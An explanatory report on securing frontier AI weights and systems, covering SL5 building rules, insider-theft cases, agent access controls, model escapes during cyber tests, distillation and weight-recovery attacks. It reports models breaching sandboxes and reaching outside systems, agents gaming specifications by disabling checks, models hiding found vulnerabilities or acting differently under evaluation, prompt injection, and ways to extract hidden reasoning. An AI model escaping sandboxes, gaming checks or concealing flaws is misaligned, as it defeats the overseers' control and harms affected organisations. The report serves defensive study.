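Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. All the SL5 network's hardware, and every desk from which someone can use the network, must be inside a protected area they call a Red Zone. Only SenL-5 holders may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times, so that a technician replacing a fan, for example, can't attach a device to a server while alone.

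Each feature of the building blocks a particular kind of attack:

- Mantraps, which are small lobbies with two interlocking doors, stop an intruder from slipping in behind an employee.
- Soundproof walls, floors and ceilings stop someone next door from listening to conversations. Windows are banned unless safety codes require them, and those need shielding.
- Radio shielding blocks the faint signals that computers give off. The racks that hold the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which cuts a signal's strength by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.
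- Power conditioning prevents an eavesdropper from learning what the machines are doing by measuring the electricity they draw.
- Hardened, alarmed conduits protect cables that leave the zone from wiretaps.

Guards have to arrive within five minutes of an alarm if secret material is out in the room, or within 15 if staff lock it in approved containers when they leave. Running servers can't be locked away like this, so the five-minute limit presumably applies. But the memory attack on Intel servers reportedly takes three minutes. An intruder who already controlled the server's software could finish before the guards arrived, so the outer fences and doors need to detect and delay him well before he reaches the racks.

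Shielding also doesn't protect against a device that an employee carries in. In October 2026, a court ordered a former OpenAI engineer to stay in custody over allegations that he had hidden a recorder in an executive conference room. Prosecutors argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The allegations are unproven, but hiding a recorder is an old and cheap method. Searches at the door and the two-person rule are better defences against it than shielding.

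The draft lets a developer choose a subset of ICD 705 depending on whether it fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas, which people can give away in conversation. Thiergart and colleagues think the directive may need updating for AI data centres. One reason might be that a large cluster needs far more cooling pipes and power cables than an ordinary secure room, and each one makes a hole in the shielding.

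The draft also lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the room, whereas the government approves intelligence facilities. That person may have to tell the chief executive that a finished data centre can't open. An outside inspector would be in a better position to refuse approval.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. By June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023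 he was setting up his own company in China. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge upheld the seven trade secret convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

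Ding was sentenced to a year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The United States then sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

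A background check on Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because the thefts began three years later. Repeating the check every 18 months would have produced at least one review between his first upload and his resignation, but he might already have copied everything by then. The draft's limits on second jobs apply more directly. Ding was presenting himself to investors as a chief executive while working for Google, and a search for his name in company records might have revealed this. A cap on outgoing data designed for a terabyte of weights would not have blocked 2,000 pages.

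The case also suggests that the threat of prosecution may not deter theft, so developers shouldn't expect criminal law to make up for weak controls. The sentence was under a year, and prosecutors could not prove the link to a foreign government that the most serious charges required. The "feeble" theft continued for most of a year despite Google's resources, and a trained spy could presumably do better.

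### Contractors who reached an unreleased model

AI companies pay large numbers of outside workers to rate answers and write examples. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors were using models without permission. They had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, the credential a program uses to send requests to a model. The contractors had access to one unreleased model, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks.

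The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning that the filters were off. The contractors got no weights or customer data. Vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms. The company conceded that, before April 2026, someone with dangerous intentions could probably have been hired by one of those vendors.

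Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) had already described a similar incident, in which a private online group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One member was a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). The two may be the same incident, but the published accounts leave this unclear.

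Deep vetting would be a poor answer here. If each interview and its follow-up took ten hours, checking 50,000 people would take 250 investigators a full year, and many of the workers would have left by then. Least privilege takes far less work. A labelling platform needs a key that works only for the models under review, and Anthropic could have blocked all access to Mythos Preview from vendors' systems. Interviews make more sense for the few people whose jobs can't be restricted this way.

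Monitoring was also weak. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from a tip. Fast containment is valuable, but the 90 minutes began only after that tip.

### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

Most developers rent at least some of their computers, so employees of other companies can walk up to machines that hold the weights. In late 2025, this led to a dispute on the forum LessWrong about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety and security commitments. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued roughly as follows:

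1. A developer's weights are at most as secure as the data centres that hold them.
2. Anthropic's policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
3. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's models, and each could gain from having a rival's weights.
4. With an executive's backing, an espionage team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
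5. Anthropic is therefore probably not protected against some of the attackers its policy covers.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely and put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. One critic thought even that was far too high, because the theft would be a serious crime and getting caught would hurt the company more than the theft could help it.

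Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections everywhere, including in its partners' data centres, without exception. He could not discuss specific partnerships. A second reply from Anthropic's side, apparently by Holden Karnofsky, said the policy did not cover this threat because a May 2025 update had excluded "sophisticated insiders".

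Much of the argument that followed was about that phrase. The policy defines these insiders as people who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka thought any ordinary reader would take "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic, and would expect the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people. He estimated that counting everyone at the partners who can reach the machines would raise the number to between 2,000 and 3,000.

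Karnofsky answered that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights and was not sure why the policy used the broader wording. He later added that partner employees who can touch the machines but have no authorised access to the weights are covered. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he did not know every detail.

This clarification leaves open whether someone with physical access to the machine can extract the weights. Another participant pointed to Nitro, a system Amazon designed so that none of its employees, however senior, can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and found no gaps that would undermine this. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. The cheap attacks on server memory in 2025 support his general point, although they targeted other companies'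 protections.

Habryka was right that the wording was unclear, since even Anthropic's side could not fully explain it. Neither side could publish evidence about Anthropic's protections, so the dispute does not show that they fail. A developer can avoid this confusion by listing its partners' technicians, administrators and executives separately in its threat model and stating which it expects to stop. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still put sophisticated insiders out of scope, according to ai.rud.is.

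### What the measures cost

In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the SL5 draft came out, Thiergart (2025) warned that several government practices would not suit AI companies. She said that clearances take too long and that many technical staff are not US citizens, including some who would be hard to replace. Strict compartmentalization would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote desert site.

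These are the impressions of someone who works closely with the companies. She gave no figures for lost research time, failed recruitment or financial cost, so it is hard to tell which measures are merely annoying and which would put a developer behind its rivals.

Simple arithmetic suggests the costs vary enormously. Staffing one post in a data centre around the clock takes about 8,760 hours a year, or 4.4 full-time employees. Adding a second person to that post would take another 4.4 employees and, at $200,000 each, cost about $880,000 a year, which is less than the reference cluster costs to run for a day. A large site would need several such posts, but the expense would still be small.

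The same rule could be very disruptive in a research office. Read literally, the draft requires an escort for anyone below SenL-5 who uses the SL5 network, because every access point is in a Red Zone. Suppose 500 researchers use the network and 50 of them are SenL-5 custodians. If each escort can watch five people, the other 450 need 90 escorts, but there are only 50 custodians. The developer would have to vet most of its researchers to the highest level or move their work off the network. Either choice would undermine the aim of having a small, carefully chosen group.

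Compartments can also slow research by preventing useful conversations, and this effect is harder to measure. A researcher whose training run keeps failing might mention it at lunch to someone on another team who solved the same problem last month. Under strict need-to-know rules, that conversation doesn't happen, and nobody learns that it would have saved three weeks. Protecting weights requires less of this secrecy than protecting research ideas, because discussing an experiment doesn't give anyone the ability to copy the weights. A developer worried mainly about weights can therefore tightly restrict access to files and machines while leaving most conversation open.

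### Should the government do the vetting?

The main argument for government involvement in vetting is that companies don't have access to the most important evidence. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has trained a promising engineer and made sure she has good references and no criminal record. A domestic intelligence agency might know that she has met one of the service's officers, but it has no routine way to tell the company. A state could afford many such recruits, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough. They suggest classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, or new laws.

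One objection to requiring security clearances is that the US normally grants them only to citizens. A developer that required them for work on its best models would lose many of its researchers, some of whom might join competitors abroad. Thiergart wants a new system that would accept anyone who is willing to work for the American side and can pass its checks.

Clearances would also give the government power over whom a company employs, and courts rarely overrule a decision to refuse one. Clearances don't reliably stop insiders either. Edward Snowden, who copied a huge number of secret files from the National Security Agency in 2013, was a contractor with a clearance. Vetting lowers the chance that any given person is a spy, but the technical limits on what one person can take still have to work when vetting fails.

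Information sharing looks like the best of the three options to try first. The government could check a short list of custodians against its own files and warn the company about specific people, without deciding who works on everything else. It would still need safeguards, because an employee who loses her job over secret evidence can't easily contest it. A classified contract would be more cumbersome, since clearances exist for access to government secrets and the contract would somehow have to cover a commercial model. New legislation could fit the problem better, but it might not pass before the task force's target date for SL5.

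## AI agents working inside the developer's systems

Background checks and confidentiality agreements work only on people, but AI agents now do part of a developer's engineering. An agent is a system in which a language model decides what to do next and does it with software tools, for example by editing code, starting an experiment or changing a server's settings. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring. This was one reason it began a company-wide security effort in April, temporarily moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

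### Neither an employee nor an ordinary program

People who write access rules usually assume that a user is either a vetted person or a predictable program. An employee has passed the company's checks and can lose her job for misusing her access. A backup program does the same thing every night, so an administrator can list the files it needs and block everything else.

An AI agent's actions are hard to predict because it decides its steps as it works. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, notes that identical prompts can lead to different actions. It also warns that models may behave differently during evaluation, so an agent that behaves safely in testing may not do so in real work.

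An attacker can also redirect an agent by planting instructions in text it reads, which is called prompt injection. If an error log contains the sentence "send this file to the following address", an engineer will find it suspicious, but a model may treat it as an instruction.

People can misuse an agent's access too. Suppose a junior researcher isn't allowed to open checkpoints, but the agent that manages storage is. If the agent copies one for her when she asks, she has bypassed the restriction without breaking into anything. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. One remedy is to let the agent take an action only if both it and the person asking have permission.

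The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of them, but in November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments and had no finished guide.

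### Practices that carry over

Much of the existing advice on access still applies to AI agents. Each agent needs its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of approved agents and their roles, refusing access to any agent that isn't in it, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running.

Many people let an agent use their login for convenience. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that this destroys accountability. If a checkpoint is deleted under an engineer's login, investigators need to know whether she or her agent deleted it. The agent should therefore have its own identity, linked to hers.

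Credentials should expire quickly, because many access tokens work for anyone who holds them. The key that exposed LiteLLM leaked in May and still worked in October. A one-hour credential would have stopped working within an hour of the leak. NIST also suggests tying a token to a private key, so that a thief needs both. Neither measure prevents an agent from misusing a valid credential before it expires.

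Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, provided the system checks them at every action. If it checks only when the agent starts, the agent may keep using an approval that no longer applies. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends splitting work between agents, so that one plans, another reads and a third makes changes. No agent should be able to change its own permissions. If an agent passes some of its permissions to another, the system should record the transfer and set an expiry time.

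Agents should run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach, and they should not be able to alter the logs. Otherwise, an agent told to free up disk space might delete the record of its own actions, even without an attacker. Software also has to pick out the few log entries that a person should see, because 500 agents each running 200 commands an hour would produce 2.4 million entries a day.

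Human approval is the hardest practice to scale. If 200 agents each ask for permission ten times a day, and each request takes one minute to review, five people would each spend nearly seven hours a day on approvals. They would soon be clicking "allow" without reading. NIST calls this consent fatigue and mentions that "flight plans", sets of planned actions that a person approves in advance, are one way to reduce it. The Australian Signals Directorate would let several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, and would also require a human's approval for high-stakes ones.

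The same guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Work on a frontier training cluster is risky and sensitive, so a developer that uses agents there goes beyond what the six agencies consider prudent.

### Repairing a failed training job

Suppose the reference model's training run stops at 2 a.m. because the program that loads its data keeps crashing. The engineer on call assigns the repair to an agent. The job system creates an identity for it, linked to her name and valid for two hours, with these permissions:

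- Read: the failed job's logs, the training code, the job's settings and the machines' error reports. The agent can see the names, sizes and hashes of checkpoints, but not the weights.
- Change: its own copy of the code and settings. It can propose changes to the real ones, but cannot make them.
- Run: approved diagnostic tools, and test jobs on a small model with public data, limited to eight chips for one hour.
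- No access: the reward model, encryption keys and the internet. It also cannot change its permissions, the monitoring system or the checks on training data.

The agent finds that a recent update to the loader fails on very long documents. It reproduces the crash on the small model and proposes a ten-line fix. Automated tests and a second agent check the fix, and the engineer reads and approves it. The job system then restarts the run from the last checkpoint, so the agent never handles the weights.

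The ban on changing data checks matters because disabling a check is sometimes the quickest way to restart a job. If the job had stopped because a data file no longer matched its recorded hash, an agent told to get training running again could remove the comparison, and the run would resume, possibly on tampered data. Meeting the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose is called specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

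Waiting half an hour for the engineer to wake up, read the fix and approve it wastes about $21,000 on a cluster that costs $1 million a day. A manager who sees this every week will be tempted to let agents restart jobs with their own code. A safer compromise is to have the job system automatically restore the last version of the loader that a person approved, and leave the new fix for her to review in the morning.

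The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would slow the repair further. It keeps experiments run by AI models outside the weight enclaves, and a repair agent would presumably have to work outside them too. The agent's fix would need testing and signing before it could run inside an enclave. Sending the agent 10 megabytes of logs would take 53 minutes at an outbound cap of 25 kilobits per second, so a program inside the enclave would have to select the relevant lines.

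The draft has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models yet, but Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against such models. This is convincing for theft, since a cap on outgoing data slows down any attempt to copy the weights out, whoever makes it. It is less convincing for sabotage, because an agent that repairs training code must be able to propose changes to it, so the main protection is reviewing those changes.

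### When models write the code and check it

NIST's 2024 profile treats human-written and AI-generated code alike because Booth and colleagues assume that a developer should check all source code before using it. This is a sensible minimum because a flaw does the same damage whoever wrote it, and after several rounds of editing nobody may know which lines came from a model. A lighter check for human-written code would also give attackers a reason to label malicious code as human-written.

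The profile defines code review as a person looking directly at the code, and code analysis as the use of tools to find problems. Each organisation decides whether to use one or both. A model that checks another model's work seems to count as a tool, so a developer could follow this part of the profile without anyone reading the code. Elsewhere, Booth and colleagues suggest considering human approval for security checks above a risk threshold, but they let the developer set the threshold.

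Equal treatment also doesn't account for how much code agents can write. If they produce 100,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer can read 2,000, the developer needs 50 full-time reviewers. Model reviewers can read code fast enough, but they may make the same mistakes as the author or as each other. If one reviewer misses 10 percent of serious flaws, adding a second whose mistakes are unrelated would reduce that to 1 percent. Adding a copy of the first reviewer that overlooks 80 percent of what the first missed would reduce it only to 8 percent.

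Poisoned training data makes this worse. If the model that writes the code has a backdoor, a reviewer built on the same model has it too, and the same trigger could affect both. A reviewer from a different model family should help, although both models may have been trained on many of the same web pages. For similar reasons, approvals from two agents shouldn't satisfy a two-person rule, especially if one engineer controls both.

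Developers can reserve human review for the code that enforces the other protections, such as permissions, monitoring, signing and limits on outbound traffic. Anthropic already runs an automated review of infrastructure code before changes take effect. But human review doesn't always improve decisions. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

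### Tests that reached real systems

Developers test a model partly to learn what it can do, so the test environment has to confine abilities that nobody has yet measured. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities. The environments had failed in different ways, and one had internet access by design.

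The misconfigured test environment Anthropic used belonged to Irregular, an outside evaluator, and the mistake came from a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access, affecting three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

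Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1 percent of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six. Checking the network connection before the tests began would have taken much less work than finding the problem in the transcripts.

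OpenAI had isolated its test machines from the internet, but they could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was itself online. Previously unknown flaws in that service let the models reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. An internal team had noticed some unapproved internet access in late May, but the company did not understand the wider implications until July.

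OpenAI disclosed a separate incident the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused a pre-release model after the model got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its test model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, internet access. According to Anthropic, the institute reported on 4 August that the model had taken unauthorised actions online. Checking that the network was sealed would not have helped, because the access was intentional. A test like this needs a network that allows connections only to approved targets, and a monitor that can stop the run. When a test of a pre-release model needs the internet, Anthropic now plans to work out with outside evaluators whether they can reliably detect and halt out-of-scope actions.

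### Safe defaults and verified isolation

Both companies paused some tests or training while they strengthened their systems. The main changes they announced were:

- No internet by default: Anthropic asks evaluators to allow only a connection to the model's own interface, and to keep the access keys outside the test environment.
- Clear limits: each prompt has to state which targets and actions are allowed. It should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no connection.
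- Automatic blocking: a new classifier at Anthropic looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Independent barriers: OpenAI has built network controls meant to ensure that one compromised service does not open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.
- Required monitoring: OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation.
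- A time limit on doubt: after the most severe alerts, OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The time limit applies fail-safe defaults to the decision to stop a costly run, so the run pauses when there is uncertainty. A false alarm that stopped the $1-million-a-day cluster for three hours would cost the developer $125,000, a modest loss unless false alarms happen every week.

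OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In a test it built after the incident, it also found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from public ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both results come from studying a known failure, so they may overstate how well these measures would work against a new one. They are still a strong reason to extend public safeguards to internal work, except where a test requires removing them.

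Verifying a sandbox's isolation means checking indirect routes to the outside as well as direct ones. A sandbox that can reach an online package service is only as isolated as that service. A developer could give the sandbox a read-only copy of approved packages, updated by a separate machine, so that no request from the sandbox leads to an outside connection. The developer would have to treat every other shared service the same way, including logging and storage.

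Testing alone can miss an escape route, as OpenAI's testing of its sandbox did. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to have the model look for a way out before the real tests begin, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This uses the model's skill at finding flaws but relies on the model to report them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an AI system may conceal a vulnerability it has found, so the evaluator should also record traffic at the outer sandbox, where the model cannot edit the record.

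## Losing a model's capabilities without losing its weights

A developer could keep every copy of its weights safe and still lose much of what makes them valuable, because customers see what the model can do and researchers know how they built it. Outsiders can exploit this in three ways:

- Distillation: they train another model on the reference model's answers, which gives them some of its skills but none of its weights.
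- Parameter recovery: they calculate some of the actual weights from the replies to carefully chosen queries.
- Leaked methods: they learn how the developer trained the model and apply the same methods to their own.

### Training on another model's answers

In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible answer. If the teacher gives pneumonia 60 percent and bronchitis 35 percent, the student also learns that the two are easy to confuse. Commercial services mostly return only text, so outsiders train on that instead. A rival who wanted the reference model's programming skill might proceed like this:

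1. Write a million programming tasks, perhaps with another model's help.
2. Send them to the reference model through ordinary accounts and save the answers.
3. Run the code in each answer and discard whatever fails its tests.
4. Fine-tune its own model to give the remaining answers to the same tasks.
5. Have the reference model grade the student's later attempts, and use the grades as rewards in further training.

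At 1,000 tokens each, the answers total a billion tokens, which the reference service produces every 17 minutes. They take up about 2 gigabytes, 0.2 percent of the size of the weights. An egress limit can't stop them, because it has to let customers' answers through. If the developer charged $20 per million tokens, the rival would pay $20,000 for them.

For that price, the rival gets only some of the model's capabilities. It needs a reasonably good model to start with, and that model improves mainly at the kinds of task it practises. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* explains that the result also depends on how many answers the rival collects and how much computing power it has. The Forum warns that a distilled model may acquire the original's strong coding abilities but little of its safety training.

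### The September 2026 advisory

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused the same three companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of distillation. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and was done "likely with Chinese government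 awareness", but presented no direct evidence that the government had directed it.

The agencies also said the companies reached American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which offer cheap access to the models and hide who is using them. When a developer blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

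The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and a later Kimi model was the leading open-weight model in December. If distillation helped Moonshot keep up, then American companies selling access to their models has helped narrow the gap between open and closed models, and the gap might widen if those companies could prevent distillation.

The agencies recommended four main defences:

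- Detection: look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and groups of accounts that act in step.
- Limits: restrict the rate of requests and the detail in the answers.
- Altered answers: give suspected distillers shallower reasoning or different wording without telling them, but inform legitimate safety researchers of any such changes.
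- Shared intelligence: exchange evidence between AI developers, cloud companies and resellers, since no single company sees a whole campaign.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry also dismissed the accusations, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

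### A common and often lawful technique

The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is common. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the American agencies accept that it is legitimate. They object to the scale of the Chinese campaigns and their methods of evasion. Sokhansanj notes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

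Sokhansanj argues that calling distillation "theft" is misleading. The distiller never enters the developer's internal systems and receives only the kind of answers any customer could get, so a trade secret claim would probably fail under current US law. Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract but usually not a computer crime, though using false identities to get around a ban might be one. He therefore wants policy to target fraudulent access and not distillation itself.

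He also questions how much distillation contributes, because DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than the other two companies and still built some of China's strongest models. The comparison includes only the exchanges Anthropic detected, and the agencies later alleged that DeepSeek had also distilled GPT, Gemini and Grok. Even a full count of exchanges couldn't show how good the models would have been without them, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

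### Reasoning that customers were not meant to see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, is especially useful to someone distilling the model because the student model can learn the method as well as the result. Developers therefore usually hide the full trace and show customers a summary at most.

In July, Sokhansanj saw no evidence that distillers were getting full hidden traces, and said the legal case would be different if they could. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to get such traces, with activity dating back to the first week of July. The operators had manipulated their interactions with the models to make them reproduce protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

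In October, the security company Xint disclosed a flaw that had let its researchers extract raw reasoning traces through OpenAI's API, according to *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026). The flaw was in compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the flaw let the researchers move traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Hidden reasoning is hard to protect because a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, and it may repeat anything it can read.

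OpenAI has since strengthened its protections. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in one internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a million attempts would yield 2,000 traces instead of 540,000. OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on summaries, so hiding the traces makes distillation less effective, though it doesn't prevent distillation from the final answers.

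Hiding a model's full reasoning also hurts honest customers. O’Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an agent is going wrong. OpenAI monitors its own models' reasoning for this purpose during internal work, but a customer who sees only a short summary can't do the same when an agent is about to delete a database.

### What the other defences cost

Account checks add work for the people most likely to need cheap or special access. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because distillers had most often exploited those programmes. In written testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping AI products easy to access. The checks also do little against a reseller that passes them and then forwards other people's requests. Anthropic found one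 network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

Rate limits are weak for a similar reason. Sixteen million exchanges spread across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a month. To make the same accounts take a year to collect that many, Anthropic would have had to limit each one to fewer than two exchanges a day, which no paying customer would accept.

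Monitoring is more promising because it can connect accounts that look harmless individually. In Anthropic's example, one prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest someone is collecting training data. Anthropic used technical details of the requests to trace accounts to particular companies, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

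Even a good detector is likely to flag honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag about 121,000 accounts, 82 percent of them belonging to honest customers. A hospital group that sends thousands of similar requests for diagnoses could easily be one of those customers.

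This makes secretly altered answers the most troubling of the agencies' recommendations. The Next Web points out that every wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers with no way of knowing. Changing only the wording would do little harm, but giving the hospital shallower reasoning could affect patients. A distiller collecting code can test each answer and discard the bad ones. The developer could instead suspend suspicious accounts openly. That would alert distillers, who might switch to new accounts, but honest customers could appeal.

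### When the attacker is a good customer

All these defences rely on detecting something unusual about the customer. Suppose a start-up in a permitted country registers under its real name, pays full price and sends 500,000 programming tasks from one account over six months. It never asks for hidden reasoning and stays within the rate limit. Then it breaks the terms of service by training a competing model on the answers.

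Access control determines who may perform which operations. On the developer's systems, this customer only asks questions and reads the answers, which it is allowed to do. Least privilege doesn't help, because the customer already has only the access needed to use the product. The violation happens later, on the start-up's own computers.

The developer can sue the distiller or close its account only after detecting the distillation. IAPS's policy paper *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that detection without credible enforcement is unlikely to change distillers' incentives, since the accused companies presumably knew they were breaking the rules.

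The developer can also prevent distillation by outsiders by keeping a model internal, where they can't query it, but this gives up the revenue and denies the model to everyone else. If the developer sells access, it can realistically aim to make distillation slower and more expensive. Forcing a rival to manage thousands of accounts is worthwhile even if some of them avoid detection.

### Recovering weights through queries

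A more literal form of copying is to calculate a model's weights from its replies. In the last step of generating a token, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers, called the hidden state, by a fixed table of weights. This gives a score for every token in its vocabulary.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has five tokens. Every list of five scores is a combination of the same two columns of weights. An outsider who collects many complete lists will find that every list is a combination of any two independent ones, which reveals the hidden state's size. The outsider can also recover the table of weights from these lists, except for an unknown change of coordinates. The same algebra works when the hidden state has thousands of numbers, but the outsider needs more queries.

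In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on OpenAI's production models. They spent less than $20 on queries to recover the final table of two small models, Ada and Babbage, up to that change of coordinates. They also found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state and estimated that recovering its table would cost under $2,000. OpenAI's interface returned only a few of the highest probabilities, but it let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, so the researchers could reconstruct the complete list of scores. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

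The attack recovered only one layer. If the reference model had a hidden state of 16,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, its final layer would hold 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3 percent of the total. The other weights are in earlier layers, where this algebra doesn't work.

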